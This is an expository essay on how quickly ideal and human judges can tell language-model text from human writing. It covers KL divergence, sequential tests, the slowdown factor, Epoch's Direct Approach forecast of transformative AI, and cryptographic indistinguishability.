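The judge's average reading time is inversely proportional to the KL divergence, which is the gap between a model's cross-entropy loss and the entropy of human text, so halving the gap doubles the number of tokens she needs. For the entropy, Liu uses 1.69 nats per token, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 as the loss that would remain even at unlimited scale. An ideal judge then needs about 18 tokens to reach 90 per cent confidence when the model's loss is 1.79, 35 when it is 1.74, and 176 when it is 1.70. When the loss is already low, a small improvement can therefore add many tokens. Lowering it from 1.70 to 1.695, or by 0.3 per cent, doubles the number she needs to about 350.

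Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, found the same connection for texts of fixed length. If a judge may mistake only a fixed share of human writers for the model, her chance of missing the model shrinks roughly as $e^{-nD}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $D$ is again the loss minus the entropy of human text. A model with a lower loss is therefore harder to detect, in that the judge needs more tokens to reach the same chance of missing it.

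But nobody knows the entropy of human text accurately. If it were 1.68 instead of 1.69, the gap for the model with a loss of 1.70 would be 0.02 instead of 0.01, and the judge would need half as many tokens. Liu collects estimates for English going back to Claude Shannon's experiments in 1951, in which people guessed the next letter of a text. Hoffmann's figure is equivalent to 0.54 bits per character, while most of the others are around 0.8. The difference is about 0.8 nats per token, eighty times the original gap of 0.01. The estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because most are upper bounds. A good compression program sets an upper limit on the information in a text, but a better program might always find more structure and lower that limit.

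Some of that structure extends over long distances. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner and colleagues (2025) used language models to measure how predictable the next character is as the model sees more of the preceding text. In many cases the text kept becoming more predictable up to at least 10,000 characters of context (over 2,000 tokens), so entropy estimates from short stretches of text are too high. Counting strings can't reach that far because the number of possible strings grows too quickly. An alphabet of 45 characters already allows about four million strings of four. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026), which estimates the entropy of models' own output this way, stops at contexts of six characters.

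The loss also gives only $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, but how quickly the judge catches the model depends on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. Liu treats the two as equal when the model is close to the human. This approximation works well for the coins, but not when the model makes rare and serious mistakes.

### A fault that appears once in a thousand tasks

Suppose an engineer makes a dangerous mistake in one of 10,000 tasks and a model does so in one of 1,000. Their work is otherwise identical, and the judge recognises every mistake. If an employer tries the model on fifty tasks, the probability that it makes no dangerous mistake is $0.999^{50}$, or about 95 per cent.

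An ideal judge learns almost nothing from such a trial. The engineer gets each task right with probability 0.9999 and the model with probability 0.999, so each correct task multiplies the odds that the worker is the engineer by only 1.0009. After fifty correct tasks, a judge who started at even odds puts the probability that the worker is human at 51 per cent. Averaged over all possible outcomes of a fifty-task trial, she can identify the worker correctly at most 52 per cent of the time.

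When the model does the work, the average evidence per task is

$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.0001} + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.9999} \approx 0.0014 \text{ nats},$$

so the formula gives $1.76/0.0014$, or about 1,250 tasks. This is the least that any test could need on average if it may be wrong 10 per cent of the time in each direction. Clearing the engineer takes even longer. The quickest way to odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a human is about 2,440 tasks in a row without a mistake.

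A judge who stops at those odds needs more than 1,250 tasks, because the formula assumes that she stops exactly on a boundary. A mistake multiplies the odds by ten, which can carry them far past 9 to 1 or leave them just short of it. If the first mistake comes after more than about 117 correct tasks, the odds have moved too far towards the engineer for that mistake to bring them to the boundary, and the judge usually has to wait for another. An exact calculation gives an average of about 1,870 tasks, about 50 per cent more than the formula. In return, she is right about 93 per cent of the time.

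Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* raises this objection to Barnett and Besiroglu's calculation. He gives the example of a model whose output is nearly always indistinguishable from a person's but occasionally contains a clear giveaway, such as a badly drawn hand or an unnatural chess move. He doesn't expect the assumption to cause much error overall. He is right about the coins, since no throw can carry the odds past 11.25 to 1, but the error can be very large when giveaways are rare. The model in the earlier example is perfect except that, once in a thousand pages, it writes something no human ever would. The divergence is then infinite, so by the formula the judge should identify the model at once. In fact she reads about 890 pages on average before answering, and 11 per cent of the time she answers "human" before the giveaway appears.

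Statisticians can correct for this. Bartroff and Tartakovsky's *Beyond boundaries* (2024) calls the simple bounds on the test's errors "very imprecise" and describes how Gary Lorden adjusted the boundaries to allow for overshoot. But no adjustment can replace evidence that hasn't appeared yet. With only fifty tasks, the employer can't reliably detect a tenfold difference in dangerous mistakes, whatever test they use.

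A real model would also differ from engineers in style, so an ideal judge might identify it on the first page. The employer would still not know how often the model makes dangerous mistakes.

### Text is not a series of independent throws

The derivation above does not apply directly to language, because each token depends on the text before it. The judge's procedure still works. For each token, she takes the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions, given all the preceding text, and these ratios multiply to the exact likelihood ratio of the whole text. But the formula for her average reading time holds only if the evidence builds up at a steady rate.

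Barnett and Besiroglu get that steady rate by treating language as a stationary ergodic process. A process is stationary if the probabilities are the same wherever in the text one starts reading, and ergodic if, roughly, any one sufficiently long text is representative of all of them. Shannon, McMillan and Breiman proved that under these conditions the average log-probability per token converges to a constant. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that natural languages are neither stationary nor ergodic, but think the approximation may still be useful. Sempere also finds it reasonable, though he wonders whether it holds for texts that contain new scientific discoveries, and over which domain of texts language is supposed to be ergodic.

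The assumption can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose the model's reports on concrete bridges differ from engineers' by 0.018 nats per token and its reports on steel bridges by only 0.002, and the judge is equally likely to get either. The average divergence is 0.01, for which the formula gives 176 tokens. But each report covers only one kind of bridge, so the judge needs about 98 tokens for concrete and 879 for steel, an average of nearly 490. When texts differ in this way, averaging the divergence first always gives too short a reading time.

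Evidence may also build up faster later in a text. Scheibner and colleagues found that models learn long-range structure only gradually during training. A partly trained model might therefore write convincing paragraphs that fit together badly, which would be easier to detect on page thirty of its bridge report than on page three. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) points out that earlier estimates show dependencies over moderate distances but not how they are structured at different scales, so we have little basis yet for a better formula.

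Dependence between observations also weakens the claim that the test is the fastest possible. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report a result by the statistician Tze Leung Lai that, for dependent observations, the test is nearly optimal when the average evidence settles quickly and the permitted error is very small, which a 10 per cent error rate is not.

### Which humans and which model?

Schnell's objection that human prose has no single distribution rules out an ideal judge only if the tester fails to say who the comparison humans are. Suppose the tester names a hundred engineers, fixes their instructions and picks one at random for each report. Then $p$ is the average of their hundred distributions, and the formula for a single output holds exactly. But the tester can't apply the result to other engineers. Helm and colleagues give an example from painting, where the human distribution might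 be Monet's own work, the work of the impressionists, or that of a class learning to paint like them. A model can pass against one of these and fail against another.

For a test meant to work in general, Schnell replaces the two distributions with a family of human sources and a family of AI sources. The judge then has to separate every human source from every AI source. He illustrates the difference with two studies. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors classified 61.3 per cent of them as AI-generated. Yang Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and reported near-perfect results, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native speakers. A tester can infer little from the second result about how well detectors would work on the first group of writers.

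The model's distribution poses the same problem, because a detector's users rarely know which model may have written a text. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) handles this by treating the AI source as a mixture of many models. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) describes an algorithm that doesn't need exact distributions. It compares scores for incoming texts with scores for known human ones and places imaginary bets that they differ. It declares the source a model once its winnings pass a limit that depends on the acceptable rate of false alarms. Like Wald's test, it can stop early, but it can detect only differences that appear in the scores.

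Even a single model has many output distributions, depending on the prompt, the system instructions and the sampling settings. If a model has learnt to predict the biased coin perfectly, its loss equals the entropy and the gap is zero. No judge can tell such a model from the coin if the user samples from it without changing the probabilities. But many users lower the temperature, which makes probable outcomes more probable. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns 60 per cent heads into 69 per cent. An ideal judge then identifies the source after about 96 throws on average. At a temperature of zero, the model gives heads every time, and the judge needs five throws.

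Discarding unlikely tokens has a similar effect. In the human texts that Garcés Arias and colleagues studied, about 8 per cent of tokens fell outside the model's fifty most probable. Suppose a model predicts human text perfectly and this share is the same at every point. If the user restricts the model to its top fifty tokens, each token it writes is $1/0.92$ times as probable from the restricted model as from a human. Each token therefore gives an ideal judge about 0.083 nats of evidence, and the judge reaches 90 per cent confidence after 27 tokens. The judge would identify a human writer sooner, after about twelve tokens on average, when the writer used a token that the restricted model could not have written.

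## The human judge as a slowed ideal judge, and the forecast built on it

A human judge doesn't know the probabilities that the ideal judge uses. An engineer may find a sentence in a bridge report odd, but she can't say that the model was 1.3 times as likely as a colleague to write it. Barnett and Besiroglu still need a human judge, because they forecast the point at which a trained expert can no longer tell a model's work from a person's. They describe this expert as an ideal judge with a handicap, and they measure the handicap with a single number, the slowdown factor $s$.

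In one version, the judge reads everything but reacts too weakly. She divides every log-likelihood ratio by $s$ before adding it to her total:

$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{q}{p}.$$

If $s$ is 10, a word that should move her log-odds by 0.5 moves them by 0.05. In the other version, the judge notices each piece of evidence with probability $1/s$, the attending fraction, and reacts as strongly as she should to the pieces she notices. For instance, a person who suspects that a model made an image may look only for visible flaws.

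In both versions, the judge's log-odds move towards the truth by an average of $D/s$ per token, where $D$ is again the KL divergence. Barnett and Besiroglu conclude that the two versions are very similar. They choose the slowdown version for simplicity and multiply the ideal judge's reading time by $s$.

### Equal averages, different accuracy

The two judges differ much more in how often they are right. Suppose $s$ is 10 and each judge gives her verdict when she feels 90 per cent sure, which means odds of 9 to 1. The slowed judge has divided all the evidence by ten, so her log-odds reach $\ln 9$ only when the evidence itself has reached $10 \ln 9$, or odds of $9^{10}$ (about 3.5 billion) to one. She is therefore practically certain to be right when she feels 90 per cent sure. The inattentive judge has odds of 9 to 1 on the evidence she noticed, so she is right about 90 per cent of the time.

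The slowed judge also reads about a quarter more than the inattentive judge, because she has to collect far stronger evidence before she stops. She needs about 22/$D$ tokens, while the inattentive judge needs 17.6/$D$, ten times the ideal judge's 1.76/$D$.

The difference is clearest when the amount of text is fixed. Suppose each judge sees a hundred throws of one of the two coins and has to say which coin it was. The slowed judge gives the same answers as the ideal judge, because dividing the total by ten doesn't change whether it is positive or negative. Both are right 84 per cent of the time. The inattentive judge notices about ten of the throws and is right about 62 per cent of the time.

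Sempere finds the slowdown assumption irritating, because people could notice that they update too slowly, estimate by how much, and update faster. If the slowed judge gets feedback and finds that she is always right when she says "90 per cent", she can multiply her updates by ten and become an ideal judge. This correction doesn't help the inattentive judge, because her confidence is already correct and she has to learn to notice more.

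Sempere guesses that people also have an error rate, and sometimes take evidence for one side as evidence for the other. Suppose a judge reads each token at full strength but in the wrong direction 45 per cent of the time. Her average update is $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.10$ of the ideal judge's, so by that measure she too has a slowdown factor of 10. But her log-odds swing up and down as much as the ideal judge's, and they soon cross a boundary by chance. If each token carries only a little evidence, she stops after about 2.4/$D$ tokens and is right only 55 per cent of the time.

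| Judge | Tokens read at 0.01 nats each | How often she is right when she says "90 per cent" |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 176 | 90% |
| Slowed, $s = 10$ | 2,200 | All but about once in 3.5 billion |
| Inattentive, $s = 10$ | 1,760 | 90% |
| Error-prone, average update one tenth | 240 | 55% |

The error-prone judge can correct for her mistakes if she knows how often she makes them, but she has to trust each token much less. In the coin example, if she misreads 45 per cent of the throws, a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time appears to land heads only 51 per cent of the time. Its divergence from a fair coin falls from 0.02 to 0.0002 nats, so to be right 90 per cent of the time she needs about a hundred times as many throws as the ideal judge, rather than ten times as many. A forecaster who knows only a judge's average update can't tell which of these multipliers to use.

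### Estimates of the slowdown factor

Barnett and Besiroglu took their values for $s$ from a poll of Epoch's staff and fitted a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a 15th percentile of 9.85 and an 85th percentile of 289. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, an online version of the forecast, gives nearly the same percentiles and a median of 53.1. It describes $s$ as perhaps its most subjective parameter, because reliable data is lacking on how quickly trained people can distinguish human from model-generated text.

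One can also estimate the slowdown factor by working backwards from an impression of an existing model. In the comments on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett's forum post about the approach, a reader judged that ChatGPT clearly met the standard for text the length of a tweet, very probably met it for a short blog post, and clearly did not meet it for a research paper. Using the report's chart of compute against text length, the reader estimated a slowdown factor of 25 to 75. This estimate at least uses an observation, but the observation is one person's opinion of how good the text was, not a measurement of how many words an expert would have needed to identify the model.

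Liu estimates $s$ from a real experiment. *Human or Not?* (2023) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people took part in over 10 million conversations in its first month. Players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Liu counts about 30 to 50 tokens from each side in a typical conversation and takes players to have been right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. He converts these accuracies to log-odds and divides by the number of tokens:

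$$\frac{\ln(6/4)}{50} \approx 0.008, \qquad \frac{\ln(7/3)}{30} \approx 0.028.$$

He rounds this to between 0.01 and 0.03 nats per token. One of the bots used GPT-4. Liu uses an estimate of GPT-4's training compute to calculate that an ideal judge should have gained 0.14 nats per token. Dividing the ideal judge's rate by the players' gives a slowdown factor of 5 to 14. Without the rounding, the upper end would be about 17.

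The conversion from accuracy to evidence is wrong, however. The coins show why. After ten throws, the best guess is right about 63 per cent of the time, and $\ln(0.63/0.37)$ is about 0.53. But ten throws provide only 0.2 nats of evidence on average, so Liu's method would overstate the evidence by a factor of more than two. When evidence comes in many small pieces, the accuracy of the best guess after $n$ tokens is roughly

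$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{nD/2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, players who are right 60 per cent of the time have used about 0.13 nats in total, and players who are right 70 per cent of the time about 0.55. The same game then implies a slowdown factor of about 7 to 53.

Even the corrected figure makes sense only for the inattentive judge. A slowed judge who has to answer after two minutes is as accurate as the ideal judge whatever her $s$ is, so her slowdown can't be estimated from her accuracy. Estimating it would have required the game to record how confident players were.

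The ideal judge's 0.14 nats is also doubtful. It is the predicted gap between GPT-4's loss on ordinary text after pretraining and the entropy of that text. But the players chatted with a version that OpenAI had trained further to act as an assistant, and some chatted with other companies' models. The chat may have given an ideal judge much more evidence than that, in which case $s$ would be higher.

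Finally, most of the players were typical judges, but the forecast is about a trained expert, who should notice more and so have a lower $s$. *Human or Not?* reports that players were right 73 per cent of the time when their partner was human, but that figure alone doesn't show skill, because a player who always answered "human" would have scored 100 per cent.

### An experiment to measure it

Barnett and Besiroglu propose a better experiment. Volunteers would read text written by either people or a model, pressing a key to reveal each word, and stop when they were 90 per cent confident of the source. The experimenters would give them plenty of practice and reward them for stopping early and for being correct about as often as they claimed. Comparing the amount they read with what an ideal judge needs would give $s$. Repeating the experiment with other kinds of text would show whether $s$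 stays the same, as the forecast assumes.

The results could also show whether the slowed judge or the inattentive judge better describes people. Volunteers who said "90 per cent" and were nearly always right would resemble the slowed judge, although they would probably soon learn from the rewards to stop earlier. If they were instead right 90 per cent of the time, but only after reading ten times as much as the ideal judge, they would resemble the inattentive judge.

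Liu doubts that the experimenters could work out how much the ideal judge needs, because they would have to know how probable each passage is as human writing. He asks what probability they should give to an unlikely phrase such as "technically fork" if it never appears in the collection of human texts. Statisticians have methods for assigning probabilities to unseen phrases, but the result depends on which method the experimenters choose.

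He suggests having volunteers distinguish between two language models instead, or between two temperatures of the same model, because the experimenters can calculate both probabilities exactly. Volunteers would pay a little play money for each further character, then bet on the source. This would measure $s$ accurately, but for a different task. An engineer who recognises a model because it misuses a technical term uses what she knows about other engineers, which wouldn't help her tell one temperature from another.

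### How the judge changes the required compute

Barnett and Besiroglu predict a model's loss from its size and training data, using the formula behind Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of the entropy of text. It is often called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that DeepMind trained to test it. If $P$ is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and $T$ the number of training tokens, then

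$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is that estimate, 1.69 nats per token, and the other two terms are the gap that gives the model away. Training takes about $C = 6PT$ arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For a given $C$, the developer chooses $P$ and $T$ to make the gap as small as possible. The best $P$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, and both terms then shrink as $C$ to the power $-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values of 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$, Liu gets

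$$\text{gap} \approx \frac{1070}{C^{0.154}} \text{ nats per token}.$$

A judge with slowdown factor $s$ reads about $1.76\,s$ divided by the gap before she is 90 per cent confident. If the model has to survive for $k$ tokens, the developer therefore needs

$$C \approx \left(\frac{1070\,k}{1.76\,s}\right)^{1/0.154}.$$

The exponent $1/0.154$ is about 6.5, so a judge who is ten times slower reduces the required compute by 6.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about three million. The 15th and 85th percentiles of Epoch's poll differ by a factor of 29, which corresponds to 9.5 orders of magnitude of compute.

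The numbers in the scaling law are uncertain. Besiroglu and other Epoch researchers re-estimated them in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed 240 data points from a graph in the original paper. Their values for $A$, $B$ and $\alpha$ did not differ significantly from the published ones, but the full set of parameters did, and the published formula fitted the points badly. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), a guide to Epoch's forecast, lists the new exponents as 0.35 and 0.37. With these, the gap shrinks as $C^{-0.18}$ instead of $C^{-0.154}$, so the model becomes harder to detect more quickly as compute increases. A tenfold change in $s$ then changes the required compute by about 5.6 orders of magnitude, and moving from one end of the polled range to the other changes it by about 8.2.

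The table shows how much compute a model needs to make the judge read 5,600 tokens before she is 90 per cent confident. Epoch AI estimates that the average scientific paper is that long.

| Judge | $s$ | Original law | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | $10^{42}$ FLOP | $10^{39}$ FLOP |
| Poll, 15th percentile | 9.85 | $10^{36}$ | $10^{33}$ |
| Poll, median | 53 | $10^{31}$ | $10^{29}$ |
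| Poll, 85th percentile | 289 | $10^{26}$ | $10^{25}$ |

Liu puts GPT-4's training at $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The re-estimated law implies that GPT-4 could already have written a whole paper without the weakest of these judges identifying it. The ideal judge would have needed about 22 tokens to identify it.

The re-estimate also reduces GPT-4's gap from 0.14 to about 0.08 nats, so Liu's method would give a slowdown factor $s$ of roughly 3 to 8. It raises the estimated entropy of text from 1.69 to 1.82 nats per token. A loss of 1.79 would then be impossible on that kind of text, because it is below the entropy. Under the original estimate, an ideal judge would need about 18 tokens at that loss.

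*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later concluded that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between model size and data is robust. That is reassuring for developers, but the forecast depends on how small the gap becomes at amounts of compute that nobody has used.

A commenter on Barnett's post objected that $E$ is only the limit for one architecture, trained in one way on one collection of text, and need not be the entropy of human writing. In his reply in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett agreed that the two may differ, partly because models can take only a limited amount of preceding text into account. If $E$ is above the true entropy, some of the gap between the model and human writing never closes, and an ideal judge can always use what remains to tell them apart.

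### From compute to dates

The method, which Barnett named the Direct Approach, was meant to forecast transformative AI, which Epoch AI defines as AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely used. Epoch AI thought automating science would be enough to cause such a change, and took a model's ability to write papers indistinguishable from scientists' as the sign that it could automate science.

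The staff poll also covered how long the model would have to remain undetected. The 15th percentile was 3,129 tokens and the 85th was 141,714, which puts the median at about 21,000, or nearly four papers. The required compute depends on this length divided by $s$, so it stays the same if the text is ten times as long and the judge is ten times slower. Under the original law, the polled range of lengths covers almost 11 orders of magnitude of compute, more than the range of $s$ does. A commenter on Barnett's post also questioned whether a paper's length is the right measure, since a very short equation may take a great deal of thought to find.

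Epoch AI's calculation gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used, so an early version implied a chance of about 12 per cent that transformative AI already existed. Epoch AI then revised the distribution to reflect that it did not. Because copying people gives only an upper bound on the compute needed, Epoch AI also moved every estimate closer to $10^{25}$ FLOP, by two sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude. For example, a requirement of $10^{39}$ FLOP became $10^{35}$.

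To get dates, the interactive model compares this requirement with projections of spending, hardware prices and improvements in algorithms. When Convergence Analysis described it in May 2024, the model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50 per cent by 2033 and 79 per cent by 2100. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports an earlier median of 2036, and Epoch AI's page now gives a median of 2029. Transformative AI did not arrive by 2025, but this is weak evidence against the forecast, which gave it only a 10 per cent chance.

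Convergence Analysis tested how much the median of 2033 depends on the judge and the length of the text:

| Setting | Median year |
|---|---|
| Default, with $s$ between 6.6 and 433 (10th to 90th percentile) | 2033 |
| $s$ between 5 and 100 | 2039 |
| $s$ between 2 and 5 | 2076 |
| Default $s$, text ten times as long | 2057 |

Assuming a better judge can therefore delay the forecast by more than forty years, with no change in what models can do. Changes in the other direction moved the forecast less. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, because the model rules out the possibility that transformative AI has already arrived.

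Convergence Analysis also put the re-estimated scaling law into Epoch's Python notebook, a separate version of the forecast. The median moved from 2054 to 2044, and the probability of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10 to 19 per cent. The two versions of the forecast differed by more than this even when they used the same law. With the original law, the notebook gave 2054 and the interactive model gave 2033. Convergence Analysis suspects that the two versions use different values for $s$ and the length of text, and calculate the required compute differently.

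Liu uses the same law to reach a very different conclusion. With $s$ at 10 and a judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1, he estimates that GPT-4 could write about 150 words before being identified as an AI. A typical paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long and would take about two billion times as much compute. If GPT-4 cost \$10 million to train, a model that could write the paper would cost $2 \times 10^{16}$ dollars, or 200 years of global GDP. Even if the world spent half its GDP on this and grew by 2 per cent a year, it would have to wait until 2133. Liu concludes that the first AI able to do science will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT, and will need something else, such as better data or a better architecture.

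Part of the disagreement is that Liu leaves out cheaper hardware and better algorithms, but much of it comes from the value he assumes for the judge's slowdown, $s$. If $s$ is 53, the poll's median, instead of 10, his calculation gives a cost of about \$400 billion instead of 200 years of GDP. If $s$ stays at 10 and the re-estimated law replaces the original, the cost is less than one year of GDP. His argument is therefore far too sensitive to these inputs to support a conclusion he calls virtually certain.

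People may accept some of the model's inputs and still reject its output. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put predictions from a forecasting tournament into the interactive model. With the superforecasters' predictions, the model gave a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75 per cent when asked directly. For the tournament's experts, the figures were 65 and 16 per cent. The forecasters may have doubted that passing as a scientist in writing would transform the economy, or may not have worked out what their predictions implied.

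To check the method without waiting for transformative AI, Barnett and Besiroglu suggested using it to estimate how much compute it takes to match people at noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then comparing the estimates with what developers actually needed. However, the estimates for these games could be far too high and still be correct as upper bounds.

### Training that no longer aims at imitation

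Since 2023, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics or programming, the score can depend on whether a proof is valid or the code passes its tests, regardless of whether a person would have written the same thing.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining breaks the link between the scaling law and the judge. Suppose engineers answer 60 per cent of a set of difficult questions correctly, and a model that has just finished pretraining does the same. Reinforcement learning then raises the model's score to 90 per cent. If an ideal judge can see which answers are right, each question now gives her about 0.23 nats of evidence, and she identifies the model after about ten questions on average. Before the extra training, she could not have identified it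 from its score. The improvement in accuracy has therefore sharply reduced the model's k-performance.

The forecast still holds as an upper bound, but the bound may now be far above what the work requires. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, remained dominant. That condition holds, since models trained by reinforcement learning still write one token at a time, but we can no longer infer from it that they learn mainly by predicting human text.

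Barnett had partly anticipated the problem. A reader objected that an important new paper goes beyond all earlier ones, so a model that matches the existing literature might only rehash it. Barnett replied that he wanted to estimate how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, rather than to copy the training text exactly. Loss on human text is only a proxy for that difficulty, and it becomes less useful once models also learn reasoning from their scores.

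He never had much confidence in the forecast. In the post that introduced the Direct Approach, he wrote that it would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he hoped it would be a better starting point than existing models. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, the post's author told a critic that the modelled distribution was not an overall view, and gave a personal estimate centred on $10^{32}$ FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude.

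Besiroglu later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. According to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and his co-founder Ege Erdil expect artificial general intelligence in 2045 or later, more than a decade after the interactive model's median for transformative AI. Epoch AI had always said that the model's output was not its authors' overall view of when transformative AI would arrive, so the later date is not a retraction.

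## Judges with limited computing power or access

The slowdown factor treats a real judge as an ideal judge who needs more text. But some differences would take too much computation for any practical judge to find from any realistic amount of text. Cryptographers rely on such differences to keep messages secret.

### Differences that no fast algorithm can find

Suppose the owner of a bridge sends an encrypted message that reads either "open" or "closed". No encrypted version of "open" can also be an encrypted version of "closed", or the recipient couldn't decrypt it. The total variation distance between the distributions of encrypted messages for the two words is therefore 1, and an ideal judge can always tell which word the owner sent. An eavesdropper could do the same by trying every possible key, but with a long enough key this would take longer than the age of the universe.

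Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, proposed a scheme that hides everything about the message from an eavesdropper who knows the encryption method. The scheme makes random choices as it encrypts, so each word has a huge number of encrypted versions. Without this randomness, anyone with the public encryption key could encrypt "open" and check whether the result matches an intercepted message. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, proved that learning anything about the message is hard for an eavesdropper with polynomially bounded computing resources, which grow no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. The proof assumes that a certain problem in number theory is hard, which nobody has proved, though nobody has found a fast way to solve it.

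Cryptographers call an algorithm that tries to tell two sources apart a distinguisher. It reads an output $x$ and answers 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers 1 for each source:

$$\text{advantage of } A = \left|\Pr_{x \sim q}[A(x)=1] - \Pr_{x \sim p}[A(x)=1]\right|.$$

Suppose a program answers 1 if a 100-token passage from a bridge report contains "in addition", and 0 otherwise. The phrase appears in 30 per cent of the model's passages and 20 per cent of engineers' passages, so the program's advantage is 0.1. If the two sources are equally likely and an answer of 1 means "model", the program is right 55 per cent of the time, the average of 30 per cent for the model's passages and 80 per cent for the engineers'.

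No judge can have a larger advantage than the ideal judge, whose advantage is the total variation distance between the two sources. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient judge has a negligible advantage, even if the ideal judge's advantage is 1.

If an efficient distinguisher can produce examples from both sources itself, as an eavesdropper with the public key can, its advantage grows at most in proportion to the number of samples it sees. For example, if no efficient algorithm has an advantage above one in a trillion on one encrypted message, none has an advantage above one in a million on a million messages.

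### From the next bit to every test

In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that a source that passes every efficient next-bit test also passes every other efficient test, including those that nobody has thought of. In a next-bit test, an algorithm sees the first few bits of a string and guesses the next one. If no efficient algorithm can do this noticeably better than chance at any position, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the strings from fair coin tosses.

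Next-bit tests are stronger than they look, because the algorithm is given all the earlier bits. Suppose a source tosses nine fair coins and then sets the tenth result to make the total number of heads even. Any nine of the ten results look perfectly random, but anyone who has seen the first nine can predict the tenth with certainty.

Yao's theorem follows from turning a successful distinguisher into a predictor. Suppose a distinguisher has advantage $\varepsilon$ on strings of $k$ bits, answering 1 more often for the source than for coin tosses. Replacing the coin tosses with bits from the source, one at a time from the left, raises the probability that the distinguisher answers 1 by $\varepsilon$ in total. At least one of the $k$ replacements must therefore raise it by $\varepsilon/k$ or more.

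To predict the bit at that position, an algorithm takes the earlier bits from the source and fills in the rest with coin tosses. It then runs the distinguisher on the resulting string. If the output is 1, the algorithm predicts the bit it tossed for that position, and otherwise it predicts the opposite bit. This prediction is right with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/k$. For example, an advantage of 0.1 on strings of 1,000 bits gives a predictor that is right at least 50.01 per cent of the time. So if no efficient predictor does that well, no efficient distinguisher has an advantage of 0.1.

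Yao's theorem compares a source with coin tosses, which human writing does not resemble. It still suggests why training a model only to predict the next token might make longer passages hard to detect as machine-written.

### Four levels of access

A judge's access to a system can matter as much as the judge's computing power. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines four levels of access for judges of programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes. Its results do not cover programs that imitate workers.

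In their example, a program estimates each patient's chance of surviving for five years, and a medical board audits it. The board sees a patient's file with an outcome, which is either what really happened or an outcome drawn at random using the program's estimate. If the program gives a patient a 70 per cent chance, the drawn outcome is "survived" 70 per cent of the time. The program passes if no judge in a chosen class can tell real outcomes from drawn ones with an advantage above $\varepsilon$.

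| Level | What the board sees | What it can newly detect | Size of a program that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | The file and the outcome | Wrong average predictions for a group | About $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for that patient | Predictions that are wrong at particular values | About $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Oracle access | Also predictions for any other patients it asks about | Errors that show only when it compares related cases | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
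| Code access | The program's full code | Errors that show in how the program works | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

Here $s$ is the size of the judge, $q$ the number of questions it may ask, and $d$ the length of a patient's file in bits. The sizes are upper bounds, and $O$ hides constant factors.

Suppose a fifth of the patients are over 70, and the program gives them an average survival chance of 60 per cent when only 40 per cent survive. A board with no access can detect the error by answering 1 whenever the patient is over 70 and survived. It answers 1 for 12 per cent of drawn outcomes and 8 per cent of real ones, an advantage of 0.04.

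Now suppose 60 per cent of these patients survive, but the program arbitrarily gives half of them an 80 per cent chance and the other half 40 per cent. The average is correct, so a board with no access misses the error unless it can work out which patients get which prediction. With sample access, it can see that only 60 per cent of the patients given an 80 per cent chance survive.

Oracle access lets the board check answers it couldn't calculate itself. In a simplified version of Dwork and colleagues' example, the program counts groups of people who all know one another. The board may not have time to count the groups of five in a large network. But it can ask the program how many groups of four there are among the people each person knows, add up the answers and divide by five. If the board has already checked that the program counts groups of four correctly, it can use the result to check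 the program's count of groups of five.

This works because the board chooses its questions after seeing the case. Dwork and colleagues prove that oracle access adds essentially nothing to sample access if the board must ask all its questions before seeing the case and may keep only a short summary of the answers. The same is true of a client who can ask an engineer only a fixed list of questions before reading her report.

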